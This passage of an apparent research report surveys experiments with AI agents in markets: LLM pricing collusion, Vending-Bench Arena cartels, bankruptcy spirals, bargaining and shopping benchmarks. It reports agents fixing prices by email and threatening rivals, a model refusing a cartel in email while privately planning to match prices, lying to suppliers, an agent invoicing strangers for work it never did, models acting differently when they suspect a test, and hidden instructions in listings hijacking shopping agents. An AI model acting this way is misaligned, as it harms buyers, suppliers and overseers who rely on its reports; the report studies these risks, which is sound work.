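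| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 32% |
| One can't see the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 23% |
| Larger model and smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 67% |
| Agent and Q-learning program, still learning | $1.58 | 8% | 24% |
| Agent and Q-learning program, no longer learning | $1.51 | 2% | 7% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | 100% |
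| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | 42% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | 26% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as theory predicts. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at about $1.60 and didn't respond when the other agent tried to go higher, so the other agent settled just below it. A difference in model size had little effect on the price. The larger model set a high price early and the smaller one learned to follow, although they took more than twice as long to settle as two equal agents.

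The result for three sellers is the most worrying, because they charged exactly the monopoly price of $2.00. That may be partly luck, since agents could easily converge on a round number. The paper's 3% figure makes the result for five sellers look more reassuring than it is. The competitive price for five sellers is about $1.31, and even the cheapest agent charged about 15% more than that in the last round.

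The paper's title calls agent collusion fragile, but its check with another model, GPT-5-mini, gives reason to doubt this. Two patient agents running that model charged $2.31. Unequal patience lowered the price to $2.00 and unequal information lowered it to $2.09, both still above the monopoly price of $1.92.

### Mixing models from different companies

Rival sellers might find it harder to predict one another if they used models from different companies. Lee tested this in October 2026 with four sellers and the cheapest available models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Each combination played 20 runs of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

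| Sellers | Average price | Share of extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

The GPT agents charged the highest prices but earned less than competing sellers would have, because their prices drifted so high that many buyers bought nothing. A regulator who looked only at profits would have wrongly concluded that the agents were competing fiercely.

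Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Sellers in mixed markets earned 31% of the extra profit overall, compared with 40% in markets where all four ran the same model, a difference that could easily be chance. Sellers in the market with one of each model earned much less than the average for identical sellers, but that difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested. Which models are present seems to matter more than how many different ones there are. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50, and prices fell from there until the agents stopped reacting.

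After round 30, Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their prices only about one time in five, so again the high prices didn't depend on reliable punishment. A rival could therefore profit by undercutting, and in mixed markets the DeepSeek agents took the largest share by charging slightly less than the others. Gemini, which did the most to keep prices high, earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. A company that chose its model by profit would have a reason to avoid Gemini, and if enough companies did so, prices might fall.

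Bichler and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, found that how a seller uses a model can matter as much as the model itself. In their market with identical products, agents that saw the full price history and chose a price every round kept prices well above cost. Other agents received a summary of their own results every 25 rounds and replied with a set of probabilities for different prices. A simple program then used those probabilities to draw the price for each round. Pairs of these agents moved toward competitive prices.

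When the researchers matched an agent that saw all prices with one that saw only its own results, the first agent sometimes held a high price and the second learned to charge slightly less. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then went back to the high price. This pattern resembles the resetting that Musolff found on Amazon, and it kept both sellers' prices above cost.

Calling a model to set every price is expensive when a sale brings in one cent. Sellers of web pages may therefore choose the cheaper arrangement, which could unintentionally benefit their customers.

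### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. In Keppo and colleagues' check with GPT-5-mini, telling patient agents to avoid collusion lowered the price from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. But in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, agents running DeepSeek-R1 still tended to collude even when told not to.

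In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment using DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning lowered prices but didn't make them fully competitive. Collusion was weaker than with GPT-4 even before the warning, so there was less collusion for it to reduce.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a written ban in a different kind of market, where two sellers of several products decide how much of each to supply. The sellers can collude by dividing the market, with each leaving some products to the other. The ban brought no reliable improvement.

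The models and the wording differed across these experiments, so it isn't clear why the instruction worked in one and failed in others. Even where it works, sellers have to give up profit voluntarily. The GPT-5-mini agents charged $1.04, far below the competitive price of $1.47, and few businesses would keep an instruction that lowered their prices that much.

### Penalties, new sellers and certificates

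Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tried public rules with penalties. One program checked the market's published results for signs of collusion, and another imposed the penalties listed in the rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without the rules and 5.6% of the 90 runs with them. The agents could still choose their own quantities, so the threat of penalties seems to have changed their decisions.

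Garra tested a similar idea by deducting expected damages, which grow with the overcharge, from the sellers' profits. If a court makes colluding sellers pay three times what they gained, collusion becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. The deduction brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the difference between Fish and colleagues' two endings. But tacit collusion is usually legal, so no court could award such damages today. On x402, a seller could also escape a penalty by changing its name.

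Garra's most effective remedy was a third seller that entered at random and competed actively. With this seller present, prices fell below the competitive level for such a market. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, a seller that came and went at random also hindered collusion more than the other changes they tested, although the programs still earned more than half of the extra profit. Easy entry therefore seems to protect against collusion better than a warning does.

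Mixing different kinds of software sometimes helps. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, a language model never settled into a stable high price with a Q-learning program, because the program did not respond to the model's attempts to coordinate. Lee's results show that buying models from different companies may not be enough.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues for certifying pricing agents by their behavior. Its researchers could steer agents toward extreme collusion or strong competition without another language model noticing the difference in what the agents wrote. The paper also reports early signs that steering toward competition carries over to new situations.

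No one has shown that such a certificate would predict behavior in a real market. Prices changed with the ending of the instructions in Fish and colleagues' experiments, with the format in Bichler and colleagues', and with the rivals in Lee's. An agent could pass the test and then collude after its owner rewrote one sentence. Testing every combination would be impractical, so a certificate might have to cover a fixed set of instructions and expire when the owner changes them.

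### Simple buyers and absent managers

Most of these experiments use the same demand formula with the same numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other markets than it seems. Fish and colleagues also point out that language models may have learned from published research on collusion. A model that recognizes the standard experiment could behave differently when it sells web pages.

The buyers are represented by a formula, so they can't bargain, place one large order to tempt a seller into a discount, or search for a cheaper seller. A buyer's agent could do all three. The products never change either, so a seller can't win customers with a faster service or cheat them with a worse one. Apart from the few tests with random entry, high prices never attract a new competitor.

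*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* responds that real markets also have features that help sellers collude, such as familiar rivals and predictable demand. This argument is fair for fuel stations, whose nearby competitors rarely change, but weaker for web services.

No manager watches the simulated sellers. Bichler and colleagues note that some commercial systems do let an agent prepare price changes for a person to approve. A manager would probably have stopped Lee's GPT agents, whose high prices were losing money. But a manager who sees only the results has no obvious reason to step in when two agents hold a price of $1.80 and profits are rising.

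## Simulated markets with cartels, price wars and fraud

The pricing agents in the previous section could see each other's prices but couldn't talk. Longer simulations add suppliers, bills and the risk of going broke. Some also let sellers write to one another, which makes explicit cartels possible.

### A year of running vending machines

In a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model can't pay for more than ten days in a row. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

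Vending-Bench Arena puts vending machines run by several models at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each gets its own score. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

These rules make the agents very patient. A dollar earned in March counts as much as one earned in December, so the discount factor from the theory section is one. The agents colluded even though the year has a known last day, which in standard theory rules out tacit collusion. Nobody can punish a price cut after the last day, so sellers expect a price war on that day. They then have nothing to lose by starting it the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

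### Agreements by email

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price agreement in the Arena. It recruited all three of its rivals, according to the fan site Claude World. Futurism reports that the price of water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, which weakened them whether or not they kept to the agreed price.

Its successor Opus 4.8 colluded less often. In one game, it considered whether anyone would report it, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It often backed such agreements with threats. After one rival cut prices, Opus 4.8 warned it that Opus and its partner had "far deeper reserves" for a price war. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. An agent that declines only to avoid a penalty will probably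 collude on x402, which has no authority to impose one.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, and only Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations. Fable 5 still finished last. It was mediocre at running a shop even without competitors, but a cartel of two is also weak when a third seller can undercut it.

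Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in a different business simulation. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Relative to the number of emails each model sent, Fable 5 wrote about coordination more than twice as often as Opus 4.8.

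In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed describes another case, in which Fable 5 refused by email to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so an authority that read only the emails would see exemplary conduct.

### The $2.15 agreement

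In July 2026, Andon Labs tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models, but they wrote to each other under human names and didn't know which model was which. Each paid $1.50 per bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

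Suppose 30 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and divide evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller earns 65 cents on ten bottles, or $6.50 a day. If only Sol drops to $2.14, Sol earns 64 cents on all 30 bottles, or $19.20. If the others match that price the next day, each seller earns $6.40 a day from then on. Sol gains $12.70 on the first day and loses ten cents a day afterward, so a cartel needs a harsher punishment than matching to survive.

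Opus 5's water sales had fallen to zero overnight, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but chose not to report it, and lowered its own price to $2.14 to match. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified. Management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act, but it never acted. If it had enforced such complaints, Sol could have used them against Opus 5 even though Sol had broken the agreement first.

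Opus 5 was no more reliable. Although it proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, it broke 11 agreements, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Broken agreements help buyers, but these saved them only a cent a bottle.

TechFeed reports that Sol won the July round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some news reports named the wrong winner. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), for example, puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, its average from running a machine with no competitors.

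### Later models that refused

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports four later Arena games in which none of these three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Comparing each model's Arena balance with what it earned alone gives a rough idea of whether the earlier cartels had paid.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
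|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

The July models formed cartels more often than the September ones, but lost at least as much to competition. This suggests that agents that often collude aren't necessarily good at using cartels to protect their profits, though the evidence is weak because the models and their rivals differed between the two rounds.

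All three September models still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. If such lies become common, suppliers will stop believing honest quotes too, and buyers will find it harder to use a real offer to get a better one.

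### Sellers that ruin each other

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, found the opposite problem, with prices too low for sellers to survive. In their first market, five sellers running the same language model offer an identical product for 365 days. Each starts with $500, pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overhead, and can't send messages. About 30 customers arrive each day, and each buys from the cheapest of a few randomly chosen sellers. A seller that runs out of money leaves for good, and no new seller replaces it.

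When customers compared three sellers, the outcome depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Bankruptcy rate | Average price at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | $1.94 |

The Gemini and GPT sellers undercut each other until they were selling at a loss, and most of them failed. The survivors then raised prices to more than three times the unit cost.

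Part of the damage comes from the simulation's rules. A seller with six customers a day has to charge about $1.33 to cover its overhead, so selling at cost eventually bankrupts it. At a loss of $2 a day, $500 would last 250 days. But Karten and colleagues also tax each seller's cash at 5%, and if the tax applies every day, as their profit formula implies, the money lasts only about 51 days. A real web service would have more time to notice that its prices were too low.

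### Why comparing prices made it worse

Letting customers compare more sellers led to more bankruptcies. The way customers divide among the sellers explains much of this. If the five prices all differ and no seller runs out of stock, 30 customers divide as follows.

| Sellers each customer compares | Cheapest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
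| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A price cut attracts nobody when customers see only one seller. If they see all five, a seller that charges one cent more than the cheapest sells nothing but still pays its overhead, so it can go bankrupt without ever selling below cost.

This qualifies the argument in the theory section that agents improve markets by making comparison easy. Buyers' agents that check every price bring a market close to the last row of the table. That is good for buyers as long as new sellers replace the failed ones. The simulation doesn't allow new sellers, but x402 makes it easy for them to enter. The simulated products are also identical, whereas a scraping service with better coverage could keep some customers at a higher price.

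### A remedy that resembles collusion

Karten and colleagues first tried to prevent the crash by prompting a seller to act as a "price anchor". The prompt instructed it never to sell below its costs, including overhead, not to follow rivals' price cuts, and to buy only as much stock as it expected to sell. The software also reminded the seller of its most successful past days.

When customers compared three sellers, the bankruptcy rate fell to 7% only when all five Gemini sellers had this prompt. When three of the five had it, the rate was above 80% for both Gemini and GPT, and for GPT that was higher than when no seller had it. A seller that holds its price while others cut theirs mainly loses customers to them. When customers compared all five sellers, more than 65% of sellers went bankrupt even if they all had the prompt.

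Training worked better. The researchers rewarded Qwen 3.5, a small open model, for healthy markets over thousands of simulated days. During training, the survival rate rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2.00. The survival rate of rivals without this training also rose, from zero to 68%.

But $2.00 is about 50% more than the $1.33 that five sellers would need to break even. To a buyer, sellers who refuse to undercut each other look much like they are tacitly colluding, whatever their reason. The paper's overall measure, the Economic Alignment Score, combines stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and sellers' profits. None of these falls when buyers pay more, so a well-run cartel could score highly. The trained model ranked first among 20 with a score of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4.

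Larger models didn't reliably score better. Mistral 7B scored 0.57, while Hermes 4, which is more than fifty times its size, scored 0.18. More capable models may therefore not solve the problem unless developers train them for it.

### One cheat with nine names

The second market in *Agent Bazaar* tests the theory of lemons and Sybil attacks. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A buyer sees up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's rating, and can buy at most one car. Afterward it learns the car's true quality and votes on whether the description was accurate. A seller's rating is the share of its last ten votes that were positive.

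One dishonest agent controls three, six or nine of the twelve seller identities. All its cars are poor, worth $5,000 each to a buyer, but it advertises them as better and writes each listing in a different style. When an identity's rating drops below 0.3, the agent abandons it and opens a new one, which starts with a rating of 0.8.

With three identities, the cheat took less than 5% of revenue. With nine, it made up 75% of the sellers but took only 10% to 17% of revenue, depending on the model the buyers used. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the cheat's fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, though ordinary buyers didn't use this difference consistently.

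The larger loss came from trade that didn't happen. Buyers made about ten purchases per round when the cheat had three identities and six when it had nine. Some of that drop comes from the simulation's design, because each fake identity replaces an honest seller. With only three honest sellers, a buyer that sees one listing from each of five random sellers has a 16% chance of seeing no honest offer. A real cheat would add fake sellers without removing honest ones, so the simulation may overstate how much trade disappears.

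In another respect, the rules favor the cheat by giving an unknown seller a rating of 0.8. This is the reverse of the dues that Friedman and Resnick recommend for newcomers, and it makes a new name worth having. But the cheat never buys its own cars to earn good ratings, a tactic that would be cheap for a seller of one-cent web pages.

Karten and colleagues also gave buyers a prompt that listed normal prices for each quality and warned that some sellers lie. When the cheat used six fake identities, the prompt cut its share of revenue by about 30% and brought buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Training the small Qwen model added little, raising the share of fake sellers it recognized from 88% to 92%. The model accepted only 17% to 33% of honest offers, so its caution hurt honest sellers too.

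### Why some agents collude and others go bankrupt

The most obvious difference between the two simulations is that agents in the Arena can message each other. An agent there can propose a price of $2.15 in a single email, while a seller in *Agent Bazaar* can only raise its own price and lose customers until the others follow, if they ever do.

But the silent agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments also kept prices high, so messages can't be the whole explanation. Those agents sold somewhat different products, had no overhead, and could see up to 100 past rounds. The sellers in *Agent Bazaar* saw only the last three days of their own results, which is hardly enough to learn that each price cut leads to another.

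A price war can also push sellers towards high prices. Fable 5 considered a price agreement with a rival because "penny wars" were hurting them both. In *Agent Bazaar*, the price war ended with a few survivors charging high prices without an agreement. Neither simulation lets in new sellers, who would make both outcomes harder to sustain. In Garra's experiments, a third seller brought prices down, which suggests that new entrants would weaken the cartels.

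The choice of model affects the outcome as much as the market's rules do. In identical markets, most Gemini sellers went bankrupt and no Sonnet sellers did. Opus 5 joined cartels in every game, but two months later its successor refused to join any. If most sellers in a real market ran the same model, an update from its developer could replace high prices with a price war, or the reverse, without any seller changing its instructions.

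### How much the simulations can prove

The number of runs is small partly because they are expensive. A simulated year costs about $476 in model fees with Opus 5.5, according to Andon Labs. *Agent Bazaar* used three runs per setting, so its bankruptcy rates of 0.87 and 0.67 mean that 13 and 10 of 15 sellers went bankrupt. Those sellers shared three markets, so one early price war could bankrupt several of them at once. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, though the differences between models are large enough to take seriously.

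A second objection is that agents told to care only about money will naturally behave badly. This is a fair objection to treating the results as evidence of how a model behaves by default. But many real owners will give their agents much the same goal. The instructions do make collusion tempting, but Opus 5.5 rejected it while pursuing that goal, so it isn't inevitable.

The hardest objection to answer is that the models often identify their environment as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder rejects the comparison with someone who misbehaves in a video game, since a model may not separate tests from real life well enough to hold back when it matters. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that a model would treat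 real customers the same way.

Suspecting a test can also make an agent more cautious. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the test and thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It placed only small orders, missed the bulk discounts and came 12th. Opus 4.8 once turned down a cartel because it was "probably against the rules". Opus 5.5's thirty refusals might therefore reflect better values or a suspicion that someone was watching, and these motives would lead to different behavior in a real market.

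Tests with real money avoid some of this uncertainty. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours the agents sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. When email providers blocked one agent, it billed strangers $12,431 through Stripe for work it hadn't done. The researchers voided all the invoices. Having real victims didn't restrain these agents, but the agents weren't competing with one another for customers, so the test doesn't show whether they would have formed a cartel. Andon Labs has since started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a competition between real businesses run by AI. One of the first, Same Day Funeral Programs, has made two sales and lost $503.

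## Experiments on buying and bargaining agents

In most of the simulations so far, customers bought whatever was cheapest. An agent that shops for a person or a firm also has to haggle, choose between sellers and decide which claims to believe. It can lose money when the other side bargains better, or when sellers learn its habits or lie to it. Using a more capable model reduces some of these losses much more than others.

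### Haggling over phones, cars and houses

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's knew its budget. Budgets ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost, where the buyer should walk away, to 120% of the retail price. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

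The researchers measured the cost of using a weak agent by comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal regardless of which models took part. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, a strong bargainer, played both sides.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
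| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

Weak agents cost sellers much more than they cost buyers. Measured by the average discount, a weak buyer gave up one to three percentage points of the retail price, while a weak seller gave up five to eleven. The average baseline price was $1.4 million, so a few houses dominate the last column, and the average discount is a better guide to ordinary goods.

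Some agents also broke their instructions. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other models did so in 0.4% to 4.8%. Sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost in 0.3% to 7.9% of cases. OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall, but it exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. A spending limit in the wallet would prevent purchases above the budget even when the agent doesn't follow instructions.

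Agents also overpaid without exceeding their budgets. With budgets of 120% of the retail price, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than retail, often after they told the seller their budget when asked. Agents with large budgets settled sooner, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can't buy anything without a discount. Still, a principal may get a better deal by setting its agent's limit below what the principal can afford.

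Other negotiations ran for all 30 rounds without a deal or a refusal. This happened most with weaker models buying on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for a lower price after the seller had given its final price.

Newer models rarely fail to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the possible gains from trade. But they needed about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the most capable models took the longest. When delay was costly, the agents lost about a third of the gains. Three rounds of model calls could easily cost more than a one-cent web page, so haggling makes sense mainly for larger purchases.

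When more money is at stake, agents can gain by negotiating for longer. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in about two rounds and scored 0.55 on a measure of the gains it kept, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75. Twelve of the 13 models did better as sellers than as buyers, so a negotiation between two copies of the same model may favor the seller.

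### Employees who didn't notice a worse deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let agents bargain over real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent that had $100 to spend and made deals without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three comparison markets. In two of them, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

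For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so using the weaker model cost sellers about 13% and buyers about 12%. Buyers lost much more than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because second-hand goods have no fixed retail price to bargain down from. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so employees couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

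Employees with weaker agents mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That difference could be chance, and a larger survey might have found a clear preference for Opus. But people normally see only one outcome, and a seller who gets $38 can't know that another agent would have got $65.

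### Taking the first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied how agents find a seller, the step before haggling, in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation built at Microsoft. They ran it with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. A customer's agent searches a directory of restaurants or building contractors and sends questions to some of them, for example about parking. The businesses' agents reply and propose orders with prices, and the customer's agent pays for one.

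A purchase is worth twice the average price of the requested items if it includes all of them, and nothing if any are missing. If a meal normally costs $11, a customer who pays $10 gains $12 when the order is complete and loses $10 when something is missing.

When the simulation gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The commercial models did better than a rule that always picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, even when they had to search for themselves, because they could ask about the other requirements. This supports the argument that agents improve markets by gathering information.

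More search results led the agents to make worse choices. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

The agents also strongly preferred the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. This preference hurts the buyer only when a later offer is better. If one scraping service instantly offers a page for three cents and another offers it for one cent half a second later, an agent that never waits pays three times as much as it needs to. Sellers then gain more from answering quickly than from charging less. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists of results did harm partly because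 agents accepted poor offers that arrived early.

The order of a list matters less to more capable models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 models to choose between real New York hotels and showed each set of options in two orders. Five small models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever controls the list could decide almost everything they buy. Most of the others responded to price and quality, but in different ways. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 spent an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini $393. The more expensive hotels may have been worth the extra money, but nobody had told the agent to prefer them.

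Kireyev also found that more capable models choose more consistently. This makes them more reliable for the people they represent but also easier to predict, so a hotel that knows which model is shopping could set its price accordingly.

### When the platform profits too

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform and six sellers learning to profit from a shopping agent's biases. The platform and sellers used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments. The shopping agent was a formula that favored products with high list positions, badges and persuasive descriptions. The platform could sell high positions, and the sellers could buy them and embellish their descriptions.

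Customers' gains fell by 27% when only the platform learned, rose by 9.6% when only the sellers did, and fell by 37% when both did. Embellishment alone did no harm because the best sellers earned the most per sale and could afford to embellish more. Once the platform sold the top positions, worse sellers could pay to rank higher. In a further test, embellishment hurt customers only when payment alone decided the ranking.

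The platform and the sellers profit from the same weakness, but none of them holds back from competing for fear of retaliation. Despite the paper's title, this isn't tacit collusion in the usual sense, and it gives competition authorities even less to prosecute.

The size of the harm depends on Affonso's assumption that position affects the agent's choice eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price. That ratio is probably too high for capable models. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that respond to price, but 14% for GPT-4o mini.

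### Persuasion and hidden instructions

Buecheler and colleagues mainly measured how much more an agent will pay for a product when one sentence is added to its description. They added the sentence to one of two similar products and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a recommendation by audio experts was worth 19.8% of the price of headphones, a claim to be the top seller was worth 21.4%, and a warning that few were left was worth 1.6%. For Claude Sonnet, the recommendation was worth 1.6% and the sales claim 8%.

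Such claims may be true, so paying something for them isn't necessarily a mistake. But GPT-4o would also pay 22.3% more for a product when told that nine in ten buyers keep it than when told that one in ten returns it, even though both descriptions state the same fact. Most of the models in this study are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, some businesses tried to manipulate shopping agents by inventing awards or satisfied customers, spreading fear about competitors, or hiding instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the most forceful hidden instructions had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and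 invented popularity also worked well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

### When every seller exaggerates

Strong models can still fail when false claims look like true ones. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market from real scraping tools like the services in this report's examples. Ten tools offered data from Amazon and ten from Instagram. The researchers ran every tool in advance, so they knew which ones could answer each of 360 questions per platform. The buyers, running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the sellers' descriptions.

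Each tool had a seller's agent that could rewrite the tool's description every round. The agent's instructions were to get the tool chosen more often, and they didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. In every market, the descriptions came to promise more data, including data the tools mostly failed to return. With four of the five seller models, the exaggeration stayed mild and the buyers did about as well as before.

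With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the tool descriptions became so alike that they no longer helped buyers choose. Buyers took the first tool on the list 61% to 79% of the time. On Amazon, the share of buyers' questions that were answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. Over the whole experiment, buyers chose tools that could answer almost nothing 12% to 27% of the time. This resembles Akerlof's market for lemons, except that every seller charged the same price and none could go out of business.

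Deception was unusually easy in this experiment because buyers saw no ratings and remembered nothing from one question to the next, so they couldn't avoid a tool that had failed them before. But an agent buying from a seller for the first time on x402 may know just as little.

Deception can be profitable even where ratings exist. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and public ratings. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tested tried to promise the same item to several buyers, partly because the platform didn't reserve items automatically. Sellers overstated an item's condition or didn't have the item in 15% of their agreed deals, and the platform still recorded these deals as completed. When sellers were instructed to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33% and their average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly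 from selling things they had never owned.

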